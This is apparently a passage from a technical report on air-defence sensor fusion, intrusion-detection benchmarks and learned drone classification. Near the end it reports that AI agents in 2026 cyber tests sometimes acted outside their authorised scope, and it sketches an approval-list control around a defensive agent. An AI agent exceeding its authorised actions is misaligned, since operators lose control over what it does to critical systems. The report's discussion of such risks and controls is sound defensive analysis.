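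In two dimensions the rule is more useful. If one radar has errors of 20 metres north–south and 200 metres east–west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of 28 metres in both directions, compared with 20 if the errors were independent. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that no rule gives a tighter safe bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. The proof does not extend to three or more estimates. Its assumption that the correlation is completely unknown is also pessimistic, because engineers often know something about how two radars' errors are related and can then use a less cautious rule.

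### When the same data return

Air defence sites share tracks over data links, and a site may receive its own data back as part of another site's track. Suppose sites North and South each track an aircraft with an independent error of 100 metres. North sends its track to South, which fuses the two and correctly calculates an error of 71 metres. South sends the result back. If North treats it as new evidence and fuses it with its original track, the calculated error drops to 58 metres, but the real error is 75 metres because North's data have been counted twice. One more such exchange, still with no new radar measurements, lowers South's calculated error to 45 metres, but its real error is 72 metres.

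Engineers call this double counting, and it also disrupts the steps after fusion. With a calculated error of 45 metres and a radar error of 50, a gate meant to reject one genuine echo in a hundred would reject about one in twenty. A tracker that treats rejected echoes as new objects may then show one aircraft as two.

The simplest remedy is to send every radar's measurements to one fusion centre, which uses each of them once. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this needs a lot of bandwidth and creates a single point of failure. If all sites start from the same estimate, they can instead send only what their own sensors have added to it, and the centre can add up these increments to get the same result as from the raw measurements. In a network without a centre, neighbours keep averaging their results and can count the same evidence more than once. Covariance intersection is the safe choice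 there, and in the example it would have kept North's error at 71 metres.

Errors in timing and alignment cause position errors of a similar size. If the software treats a report that arrives 300 milliseconds late as current, it places an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second 75 metres from its true position. The tracker should keep a short history, insert the report at the time of measurement and recalculate everything after it. A radar whose bearing is off by a tenth of a degree misplaces an aircraft 100 kilometres away by about 175 metres. This error repeats on every sweep, so averaging doesn't remove it. Gammelli and colleagues describe adding such a bias to *x* as another unknown, which the filter can then estimate by comparing the radar's measurements with those from other sensors.

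### Two sensors that both indicate "hostile"

Identities combine by Bayes' rule, in the odds form used earlier for intrusion alarms. Suppose 1% of tracks are hostile, so the odds are 1 to 99 before any sensor reports. A likelihood ratio states how much more often a sensor gives a certain answer for hostile objects than for harmless ones. If two sensors each have a ratio of 20 for the answer "hostile", and both give that answer, multiplying gives

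(1/99) × 20 × 20 ≈ 4,

or odds of about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Multiplication is correct only if the sensors are conditionally independent, which means that when an object is harmless, a mistake by one sensor does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's error, its answer adds nothing and the odds stay at 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. In both cases, the display can show two sensors agreeing that the track is hostile.

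Most real pairs of sensors probably fall between these cases. In the table, each sensor detects 80% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 20. The second sensor's result is sometimes a copy of the first's and is otherwise independent of it.

| How often the second sensor copies the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|
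| Never | 400 | 80% |
| One time in ten | 121 | 55% |
| Half the time | 35 | 26% |
| Always | 20 | 17% |

The two sensors' independent mistakes coincide in only 0.16% of harmless cases in this example, so even a small number of shared mistakes soon outnumbers these coincidences. Sensors may share mistakes because they use the same outdated flight-plan feed, because engineers trained both classifiers on the same recordings, or because one site's label reached the other over a data link. An intruder could also cause shared mistakes by altering a feed that both sensors use.

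The cautious approach of covariance intersection can also be used to combine evidence about an object's identity. If the software raises each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to one, two ratios of 20 combine to 20, and the resulting probability is 17%. This is correct when the sensors supply copies of the same evidence, but it wastes much of the information from independent sensors, which in air defence could mean recognising a missile too late. It is better to measure how often the sensors fail together than to assume that they are fully independent or that they duplicate each other.

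### Where learned models replace the formulas

In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) see a role for machine learning in detecting, tracking and identifying drones. The least intrusive use is a classifier that reads the radar return and passes a label or a score to a conventional tracker. The classifier can use patterns that are hard to write down, such as the flicker that rotor blades add to an echo, but its performance depends on its training examples. In the paper's hypothetical case, a supplier trains a radar network only on fixed-wing drones, and the system misses a rotary-wing drone at a public event.

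Engineers can also replace the detector and keep the rest of the system. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), research supported by Australia's defence science organisation, uses a transformer to find targets among the sharp false echoes that waves produce. A transformer is a neural network that weighs every part of its input against every other part. A Bernoulli tracker then follows the targets, storing each possible object's estimated position and the probability that it exists. The transformer's scores also help determine where new tracks start, so a badly scaled score would affect the number of tracks as well as their labels.

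In learned association, a network replaces *D*² as the measure of how well each echo matches each track. It may use the shape of an echo as well as its position. An exact algorithm can still choose the best set of pairs, and a Kalman filter can still calculate the errors. People can therefore inspect most of the chain, although nobody can derive the network's values from a stated model of the radar.

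A transformer can also do the whole tracking task. The best possible tracker would have to consider far too many matches between measurements and objects, so conventional trackers approximate, and their approximations get worse as matching gets harder. *Next Generation Multitarget Trackers* (2021) introduces MT3, a network that learns from examples to go from measurements to objects without working through a list of matches. Its successor, described in *Can Deep Learning be Applied to Model-Based Multi-Object Tracking?* (2022), matched leading conventional trackers on simple tasks and beat them on harder ones, where one would expect a learned tracker to do best. But MT3 was tested on the assumption that the models of motion and measurement were correct, and an enemy pilot has good reason to fly in ways the training examples did not include.

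Models that judge intent are the least well founded, because no sensor measures intent. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026), a design by an independent researcher, describes each moment of a drone's flight with 18 numbers, including its speed, its distance from the protected site and how long it has hovered. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier in a sequence as it processes the rest, takes 30 seconds of these numbers and assigns one of six intents. It learned these intents from simulated flights, so "attack" means a flight path that the simulation's designer considered typical of an attack. According to Bayizere, the features that distinguish an attack run appear only in the last five to eight seconds of the window. A real attacker could probably delay them further, and a lost hobby pilot might produce them by accident.

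### From error estimates to confidence scores

A Kalman filter's covariance is in metres and metres per second. The next filter can use it as a weight, an engineer can trace it back to assumptions about the radar, and *r*²/*S* tests it during operation. A classifier usually produces a score for each class instead. Its last layer computes a number *sᵢ* for class *i* and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the softmax formula,

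*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σexp(*sⱼ*).

The scores add up to one and look like probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. It also divides the total score among the known classes, so a type of aircraft absent from the training data still gets a label, possibly with a high score. The scores do not show which errors the classifier shares with other sensors.

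Bayizere's system shows how a fusion program can misuse such numbers. Its threat score was mainly a weighted sum of the outputs of radio, sound and camera detectors. Each detector reported its confidence in whatever label it had chosen, so a confident "no drone" result also raised the threat score. With only background noise as input, three "no drone" results produced a score of 0.68, in the system's second-highest alert level, which calls for an emergency response. Bayizere found the fault and now uses a separate probability that a drone is present, but describes the alert thresholds as uncalibrated.

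Calibration means adjusting scores until they match observed frequencies. Engineers run the classifier on labelled examples that it has not seen, group the answers by score and count how many in each group are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

Σ(*n_b*/*n*)|*a_b* − *c_b*|,

where *n_b* of the *n* answers fall in group *b*, *a_b* is the share of them that are right and *c_b* is their average score. If answers scored at 95% are right only 82% of the time, the classifier is overconfident. Temperature scaling divides every *sᵢ* by a constant *T* chosen on the labelled examples. For two classes with *s* values of 4 and 1, softmax gives 95% for the first class, and with *T* = 2 it gives 82%. The order of the classes does not change, so temperature scaling corrects the confidence without correcting any labels.

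Networks that estimate positions can also produce an error estimate. Engineers then check that the true position lies inside the stated 99% region 99% of the time, which is much the same test as monitoring *r*²/*S*. An error estimate checked this way provides much of what the covariance did, for conditions like those in the test data.

A change in the base rate alone can make calibrated scores inaccurate. If half the training objects were hostile, a perfectly calibrated score of 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In airspace where 1% of tracks are hostile, the same radar return implies a probability of about 16%. The score can be corrected by dividing its odds by the odds of a hostile object in the training data and multiplying by those in the airspace. This requires an estimate of the odds in the airspace, which may change within minutes when an attack begins.

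Calibrating each classifier separately also does not resolve the difference between 80% and 17%, because two classifiers can both score perfectly on this measure and still misclassify the same harmless aircraft. To find out how often this happens, testers have to run both on the same objects at the same time and count the mistakes they share. Bayizere could not do this because the radio, sound and camera data came from three unrelated collections.

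## Laboratory tests of intrusion detection

Researchers usually measure an intrusion detector's detection rate and false alarm rate on public datasets of recorded network traffic in which every entry is labelled. Scores above 99% are common, but they often fall steeply when the same detector is tested on a new kind of attack or a different network. Some high scores also reflect errors in the datasets.

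### Errors in a widely used dataset

The Canadian Institute of Cybersecurity released CICIDS2017, one of the most popular datasets, in 2017. The institute had built a test network in which programs imitated ordinary users while attack tools ran at set times. A program called CICFlowMeter then divided the traffic into flows, each consisting of the packets exchanged over one connection between two machines. The dataset describes each of its 2.8 million flows with about 80 numbers, such as duration and average packet length. In a typical test, researchers train a model on most of the flows and score it on the rest.

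In 2021 Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went through the recordings by hand for *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. They found that CICFlowMeter ended a flow as soon as one machine signalled that it had finished sending. A connection closes only when both machines have done so, so the last few packets became a separate flow. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. Each was given the same label as its connection, so two closing packets could count as an attack.

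The labels were also faulty because the institute had labelled any flow between an attacker and a victim during the right time window as an attack, without checking its contents. In the botnet class, two out of three connection attempts had failed and carried nothing malicious. The largest attack class came from a tool called Hulk, which is supposed to exhaust a web server by holding connections open, but the version in the test asked the server to close them.

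Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, relabelled the empty ones and trained a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. The table gives its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is low if either is low.

| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
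| Web script injection | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The average over all classes, weighted by class size, was 0.99 both times. On the original data the model missed 55% of the botnet flows, but these were only 0.07% of the dataset, so the misses lowered overall accuracy by about 0.04 percentage points. The model had also learned to recognise botnet traffic by the packets that reset a failed connection, which a working botnet would not need to send.

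Other researchers have confirmed that the problem is general. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further faults in labelling and packet capture. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), labelling by address and time is common, and some datasets also have wrong timestamps or undocumented gaps. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of seven popular datasets that found six recurring design flaws, including limited variety and ambiguous labels. These flaws were associated with poor results on working networks.

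Even a dataset without errors gives a misleading idea of precision. About a fifth of the flows in CICIDS2017 are labelled as attacks. On such data, a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99.6%. On the network in the earlier example, where ten events in a million were hostile, the same detector's precision was about 1%.

### Mistakes in the tests themselves

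Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed ten common mistakes and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and found at least three of the mistakes in every one. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real task. In 73%, information that would be unavailable in practice had leaked into training, for instance from the test data or from later recordings. More than half relied on laboratory tests without adequately discussing their practical limits.

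The 30 papers were a selection. Authors replied for 13 of them and agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average, though all who replied accepted that at least one of the mistakes might apply to their own work.

Arp and colleagues also tested whether such mistakes change results. They ran a far simpler method on the recording of a botnet infection that Mirsky and colleagues had used for Kitsune, a detector built from a group of autoencoders. The simpler method counts the packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the number is outside the usual range. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack had flooded the small network, and normal traffic seemed to stop as soon as the attack began.

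Arp and colleagues argue that this test was too easy to show whether the autoencoders are needed. They do not recommend counting packets as a defence, and it would miss a quiet intruder. Tests of detectors that watch processes and files inside a computer have a similar problem. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a comparison in which a lightweight detector, Velox, matched or beat more complex ones on many DARPA datasets. Anyone buying a learned detector for an air defence network could reasonably ask how much better it is than a few fixed rules on the same data.

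### New attacks and new networks

Armed forces want learned detectors mainly for attacks that nobody has described yet. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested how well models detect unfamiliar attacks, using a corrected release of CICIDS2017. He grouped the attacks into six families, trained the models with one family left out, and measured how much of that family they detected. He repeated this for each family, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1%.

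| Model | Known attacks detected | Known attacks, later traffic | Attacks from an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost, trees that correct one another | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | not tested | 22.8% |

The first column comes from a random split of the flows, which puts parts of the same attack session into both the training and the test data. For the second column, Zaro trained the models on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest. Detection fell slightly, but the false alarm rate rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, even though the recordings cover just five days. That is 4,000 to 6,000 extra false alarms per million harmless events.

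Zaro originally planned to test only slightly altered versions of known attacks, which other researchers have also used as a substitute for new ones. He added the unseen attack families as a check. The models still detected at least 90.9% of the altered attacks. A supplier could truthfully report that figure as resistance to evasion, but a buyer could mistake it for an ability to find new attacks.

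Anomaly detectors trained only on normal traffic did not close the gap either, which weakens one of the main arguments for them. These results come from a single preprint about one test network, and the average gives equal weight to every family, including one with only 32 test flows. But the gap also appeared on the dataset's 2018 successor, where it ranged from 16 to 68 percentage points.

Moving a detector to another network causes a similar fall. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small models on traffic from one industrial test network and tested them on traffic from two others. They cite a 2024 study by Cantone and colleagues in which four classifiers had nearly perfect scores on data from the network they were trained on, but scored at the level of chance on data from other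 networks.

Hakim and colleagues also looked for the cause. Their two best models relied mostly on port numbers, which show roughly what service a connection uses. The researchers had already grouped the ports into broad categories so that the models could not memorise individual ones, but the models used the categories as a shortcut instead. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in one new network's, and 435 times as common as in the other's.

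The comparison itself can cause part of such a fall. Datasets record different features, so researchers have to discard or fill in those the datasets do not share. In this test, one of the two new networks had no data on four of the 16 features, and the researchers filled them with zeros. The two datasets in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) had only seven features in common. The random forest, the paper's best model when trained and tested on the same dataset, did much worse when trained on either dataset and tested on the other.

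When Hakim and colleagues tested with the natural proportions of attacks and normal records instead of equal numbers of each, a different network could appear to be the harder one. Some models recovered well after further training on a small labelled sample from the new network, but others did not. For an air defence, that sample would have to include attacks on its own network, and it may have very few examples.

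Fixed rules can do better than a trained model on data unlike its training data. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) compares the two on one labelled recording with 105 attacks. Suricata, a rule-based detector, detected 61 attacks and raised 97 false alarms. The random forest detected one attack and raised no false alarms. Like the staged detectors described earlier, the combined system counted an attack only when both methods flagged it, so it detected only the one the forest had detected.

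### Manipulated radar data

Cohen and colleagues' RadArnomaly is the published test closest to air defence. It used 90,243 messages from four radars in operational use, with about half the messages coming from one radar. The recordings contained no attacks, so the researchers created four kinds by altering the data. In three, they changed one field throughout a track (the type of object, the marking as hostile or the flag for a raised alert), replacing the true value with another valid value chosen at random. In the fourth, they deleted at least ten messages in a row, which would make an object temporarily disappear from the screen.

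The autoencoder described earlier checks messages for the false values. It cannot examine a message that never arrives, so a second, recurrent network monitors message timing. This network uses the last five messages of a track to predict how long the next will take to arrive. It raises an alarm if its error is more than one standard deviation above the average error on normal tracks.

The results depend on how the researchers divided the recordings. When Cohen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on three radars and tested it on the fourth, it caught 76% of the false object types, 91% of the false hostile or friendly markings and 96% of the false alert flags, with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. The 1.59% rate quoted earlier comes from an easier test, in which they trained on the first nine-tenths of a radar's recording and tested on the last tenth. In a third test, they trained on three radars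 plus the first tenth of the fourth. Detection fell to between 71% and 77% and false alarms rose to 9%, even though the training data now included part of the fourth radar's recording. The fragile threshold rule described earlier may be the cause, since there were so few recordings.

The test data were also small and contained many attacks. Half the messages in the tests of false values were hostile, so precision in those tests is a poor guide to precision in use. For the deleted messages, the researchers attacked each track once, which gave 606 attacks among about 91,000 normal messages. At the average rates for a new radar, 90% detection and 2.3% false alarms, the system would raise about 545 true alarms and 2,100 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct even with an attack on every track.

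A typical radar sends 400 messages a minute, so a false alarm rate of 2% means eight false alarms to follow up each minute, or over 11,000 a day. Cohen and colleagues consider this workload practical, but a person who also has to watch the sky could hardly check even the shorter list that grouping the messages by track would produce.

An ordinary laptop processor handled 20,000 messages a second, so the delay comes from waiting for evidence, not from calculation. The timing network detects a gap only when the next message arrives. With a sweep every four seconds, ten deleted messages hide an object for about 40 seconds, half of the 81 seconds available in the earlier missile example. If the intruder deletes the rest of the track, no later message arrives to trigger the alarm. A simple timer would detect the missing messages, but it would also go off whenever an aircraft landed or left the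 radar's range.

The simulated intruder's method was also crude. It changed only one field at random, so a track marked as a bird might still move like an aeroplane. A more careful intruder could replay the complete track of a real airliner from an earlier day. Its values would all be consistent with each other, so the autoencoder would be unlikely to flag it. Comparing the track with data from a second radar would be a better defence, provided the intruder did not control both radars.

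Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) later studied the same threat at sea in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System*. They altered the picture on a ship's radar display and built a detector that examines the radar video without requiring changes to the ship. They found the attacks fairly easy to carry out and hard to notice, and the detector effective, but they tested both in a simulation. For military data links, the AnoMili result described earlier is still the best documented, but there is no good reason to expect the same figures on the links between air defence sites, which are less regular.

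### What analysts say about false alarms

The people who handle alarms can help judge how many false ones are manageable. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks. One of the centres belonged to a British defence organisation. They also surveyed 20 analysts, of whom 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed.

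The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" both for real false alarms, where nothing relevant has happened, and for what one analyst called benign triggers, where the tool has correctly found what it was looking for but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, one client sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

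This may explain why an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that staff did not regard false alarms as a major problem. It also limits what a public dataset can measure. Whether an alarm is useful often depends on local knowledge, such as which old software an organisation has decided to keep. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic from a new security tool because the people who installed it hadn't told them. Military secrecy can make such knowledge harder to get. One analyst said that some clients' network diagrams were classified and that he would never see them.

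These complaints come from interviews with participants recruited through their managers, and nobody counted the alarms. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the complaints are mostly about fixed rules and don't show whether machine-learning detectors would be better or worse.

In a small field test reported in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave correct justifications. That matters when an analyst has to persuade an air defence commander to distrust a radar, because the commander will want to know why.

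### Software that responds to its own alarms

A detector that could also remove an intruder would save time, but the risk of false alarms is the main reason to hesitate about automatic removal. In 2013, attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target even though its detection tool had raised an alarm. The tool could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, switching it off is common because most security teams don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business.

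Researchers train some automatic defenders by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulated network, gains or loses points for the results, and gradually learns which actions score well. Defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States set up the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, to compare such programs. In one version, the defender can inspect machines, remove an intruder's software, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. It loses points when the attacker controls a machine, and also for restoring one, because that interrupts the users.

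How readily the defender restores machines depends on the points assigned to each outcome. Suppose it loses one point for restoring a machine and ten for leaving an intruder on it. Restoring is then worthwhile if the probability of an intrusion is above 10%, so after an alarm with a precision of 1%, as in the earlier example, the defender should look for more evidence first. If the designers set the penalty for leaving an intruder at 1,000 points, restoring is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, and the defender would restore a machine after each of the 1,010 daily alarms, about one every 85 seconds.

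In air defence, the harm done by a defensive action changes from hour to hour. Restarting a fusion computer on a quiet night may do little harm if a back-up site has taken over, but during a missile attack it could do more harm than the intruder. An attacker who knew how the defensive software worked could deliberately produce suspicious traffic to make it cut off a healthy radar. A good score against a competition's scripted attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well the software would perform against an opponent who had studied it.

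A language model can be a more flexible defender when built into an agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own steps, because it can read alarms, search logs and propose a response. The HIDBench results described earlier suggest that the performance of language models also depends heavily on the test data. Moosmann and colleagues found that people were often right without being able to say why, and scoring only an agent's final verdict would miss the same problem. A test of an agent that can act needs to record each command it gave and whether the evidence at that moment justified it.

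OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had sometimes acted outside their authorised scope during cyber tests. Those agents had been told to attack, and a defensive agent may behave differently. Even so, an air defence should not rely on written instructions to keep an agent within limits. The agent's account could let it read logs and request actions, while a separate program with fixed rules would carry out only the actions on an approved list. That list might include isolating an office computer, but a person would have to approve disconnecting a radar, changing an identity label or restarting a fusion computer. The agent should not be able to edit the list.

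### What laboratory scores cannot show

Some of the missing figures can only come from the air-defence network itself. Operators could run a detector there for several months, without letting it act, and count its false alarms in busy and quiet periods. They would also learn how many alarms have harmless explanations that only local staff know, but they would learn little about how many intrusions the detector missed.

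Air defence operators have good reasons not to publish recordings of their traffic, and Cohen and colleagues withheld details of their radar data for privacy reasons. Outside researchers therefore cannot repeat the most relevant tests or look for the kind of errors that Engelen and colleagues found in a public dataset. A military buyer could instead give several independent teams access to the same protected recordings and keep some of the attacks secret from the supplier.

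Recorded attacks also unfold in the same way whatever the detector does, whereas a real intruder who notices a blocked connection will try another route, wait or attack the detector itself. Measuring how well a detector works against intruders who adapt requires skilled people trying to get in, as in cyber exercises and audits of weapon systems.

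## Laboratory tests of learned radar classification and sensor fusion

In laboratory tests, learned classifiers make few errors separating drones from birds, provided the drones resemble those in the training data. Most published tests use simulated echoes or small collections of recordings, and scores can fall sharply on an unfamiliar type of drone. Adding other sensors often helps, but one bad sensor or a mistake in the fusion software can still make the result wrong.

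### Rotors, wings and micro-Doppler

Echo strength is a poor guide to whether a small object is a drone or a bird. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which the two reflected radar about equally well. Drones and birds also fly at similar heights and speeds, as *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* notes, but their moving parts differ much more.

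An echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out, and an echo from a receding object at a slightly lower one. This is the Doppler shift. A drone's body produces one shift, while its rotor blades, which move towards the radar on one side and away from it on the other, spread the echo over a range of frequencies. Engineers call this extra pattern micro-Doppler. For a blade tip moving at speed *v* and a radar with wavelength *λ*, the largest shift is

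2*v*/*λ*,

if the radar views the rotor edge-on. From directly below, the blades move neither towards the radar nor away from it, and most of the pattern disappears.

*Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) lists typical values. The DJI Phantom 4, a small four-rotor drone, has 12-centimetre blades that turn 70 to 85 times a second. At 80 turns a second, the blade tips move at about 60 metres a second (2π × 0.12 × 80). A radar with a wavelength of 8.6 centimetres measures frequency shifts of up to 1,400 hertz either side of the shift from the drone's body, in a pattern that repeats 160 times a second because each rotor has two blades. A bird beats its wings only 3 to 12 times a second, and wingtips moving at 6 metres a second shift the echo by about 140 hertz. Larger aircraft usually stand out by their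 speed and strong echo, and their propellers, helicopter rotors or engine fans add their own patterns.

Software cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces, calculates the strength of each frequency in each piece and plots the result as an image called a spectrogram. A convolutional network then applies small learned filters across the image and converts their outputs into a score for each class.

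All this requires the radar to keep its beam on the target for long enough. A radar that sweeps the sky every four seconds with a beam 1.5 degrees wide illuminates each object for only 17 milliseconds per sweep. In that time the Phantom's rotors turn just over once, and a bird completes less than a quarter of a wing beat. A national surveillance radar may therefore need help from a second radar that can keep its beam on the object.

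### Scores on familiar drones

In the largest recent test, a simulation, Luo, Chu and colleagues (*AirGuard*, 2026) modelled a mobile-phone base station that also works as a radar. They calculated the echoes of six types of drone and nine species of bird in 3,600 flights of about an eighth of a second each. They then added random noise to each flight's echo at 11 levels, six times per level, which gave 237,600 samples. Their network took as input the spectrogram and a range profile, which shows how the echo is distributed along the object's length.

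Using both the range profile and the spectrogram, the network classified 99.4% of test cases correctly. It mislabelled between 0.3% and 1.4% of the birds of each species as drones. With the range profile alone, it mistook 38% of owls for drones, and with the spectrogram alone, it mistook 5% of eagles for drones. The two images evidently contain different information, although they come from the same radar and a fault in that radar would affect both.

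Averaged over the nine species, the false alarm rate is about 0.8%. If 10,000 birds and ten drones passed a site in a day, the network would raise about 77 false alarms, and about one alarm in nine would be for a drone. The test may also have been too easy. Luo and colleagues report how many images they put into the training and test sets, but not whether they kept all the noisy copies of one flight in the same set.

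A classifier's measured accuracy can depend on how the test images are chosen. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* (Karahan and Şanlıöz, 2026) examined 4,849 published spectrograms from a real radar, in six classes that include three kinds of rotor, a quadcopter and a mechanical bird. With a random split of the images, a standard classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rates for the six classes) of 97.7%. When tested on images from the end of each class's file sequence, it reached 88.6%.

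The archive has no information about recording sessions, so nobody outside the original project can say why the order of the files matters. If neighbouring files came from the same session, a random division would have tested the classifier on conditions already present in its training data. Karahan and Şanlıöz also found that all 800 images of the mechanical bird were half as wide and half as high as the others. A program could have separated that class perfectly by file dimensions alone. They did not give their classifiers this information directly, but other researchers using the archive need to check that image size does not affect their results.

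### Unfamiliar drones

Luo and colleagues also trained their network on only some of the types and tested it on all of them. The table gives the share of each drone type that the network labelled as a drone.

| Drone | Trained on Mavic 3 and Mini 2 | Trained on Mavic 3, Ehang and six-rotor |
|---|---|---|
| Mavic 3, four rotors | 99.97% (known) | 99.55% (known) |
| Mini 2, four rotors | 99.93% (known) | 96.21% |
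| Avata, four rotors | 99.56% | 88.35% |
| Inspire 2, four rotors | 91.21% | 98.99% |
| Six-rotor drone | 66.78% | 99.21% (known) |
| Ehang, eight rotors | 4.49% | 99.73% (known) |

A network trained to classify radar echoes as drones or birds had only small four-rotor drones, crows and eagles in its training data. It labelled the eight-rotor Ehang as a bird more than 95% of the time, apparently because the Ehang's echo was closer to the birds' echoes than to the small drones'. It also labelled about 12% of parrots and kingfishers, which were also missing from its training data, as drones.

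Luo and colleagues conclude that the training data must cover most types of drone and bird. The second column supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the three drones still unfamiliar to the network all had four rotors, like the Mavic 3 in its training data. The column therefore does not show how well the network detects an unfamiliar design. Even so, the detection rate for the Avata fell from 99.6% to 88.4%. Some mixtures of training data evidently work better than others for a given drone, and a defender cannot choose the mixture to suit a drone they have not encountered.

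According to *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), classifiers that identify drones by their radio signals also misclassify an unfamiliar signal as a known one if they are designed only for known drones.

### Weak signals, clutter and jamming

Engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 decibels signal and noise are equally strong, at 20 the signal is 100 times stronger, and at 25 it is about 316 times stronger. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* tested a classifier on one bird class and three drone classes, using 300 training samples and 500 test samples per class at each signal level. The classifier identified about 95% of birds correctly at 20 decibels and 99% at 25, but it was much less accurate at telling the drones apart. Even with strong signals, accuracy levelled off at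 72% to 75% over all four classes and at about 63% among the three drone classes.

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so moving an object only a third further away weakens its echo by 5 decibels. In this test, that loss would raise the share of birds mistaken for drones from about 1% to 5%. A site with 10,000 birds a day would then have 500 false alarms a day instead of 100.

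Luo and colleagues report 98.5% accuracy even at signal-to-noise ratios below 0 decibels, but this seemingly far better result is not comparable with the other test's. They measured the ratio for each individual sample of the echo, before the software combined many thousands of samples into an image. Combining samples strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Comparing radar classifiers therefore requires knowing at which point in the processing each supplier measured the ratio.

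Random noise is also a poor substitute for clutter, the unwanted echoes from the surroundings. Janssens and Middeldorp note that small drones mostly fly close to the ground, where clutter makes them harder to detect. A radar can filter out buildings because they do not move, but swaying branches, road traffic and wind turbines produce Doppler shifts of their own, which a classifier has to learn for each site.

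Jamming can add noise or deceive the radar with false echoes. Noise makes every echo relatively weaker, and raising the noise level by 12 decibels halves the distance at which a classifier gets a given signal quality. Operators may at least notice the noise. If false echoes contain a plausible rotor pattern, a classifier has no basis for rejecting them, because it was trained to recognise the pattern and not to identify its source. The simulations of Luo and colleagues and of Kulhandjian and Aslanyan varied only the noise level, so their scores do not measure resistance to deception.

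### Three correct readings and a score of 0.68

A second kind of sensor can help where radar performs poorly. In *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025), a network that combined outdoor radar and microphone data did better than earlier methods, although background noise strongly affected the microphones. The benefit depends on whether the fusion software interprets each sensor's output correctly, which Bayizere's drone detector initially failed to do.

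As described earlier, its radio, sound and camera detectors all correctly found no drone in background noise, and the software combined their results into a threat score of 0.68. The formula was

*T* = 0.35*R* + 0.25*A* + 0.30*V* + 0.10*C*,

where *R*, *A* and *V* are the confidence values from the radio, sound and camera detectors and *C* is a score for context, such as the time of day. If the context score was zero, a threat score of 0.68 means that the detectors were on average about 76% confident in the answer "no drone". The formula needed the probability that a drone was present, which would have been 24%. That gives a threat score of 0.22, within the lowest alert level, at which the system only logs the event.

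The original formula produced its worst false alarms when the detectors correctly reported an empty sky with high confidence. If all three had done so with 95% confidence, the score would have been 0.855, just inside the highest alert level, which calls for a full lockdown.

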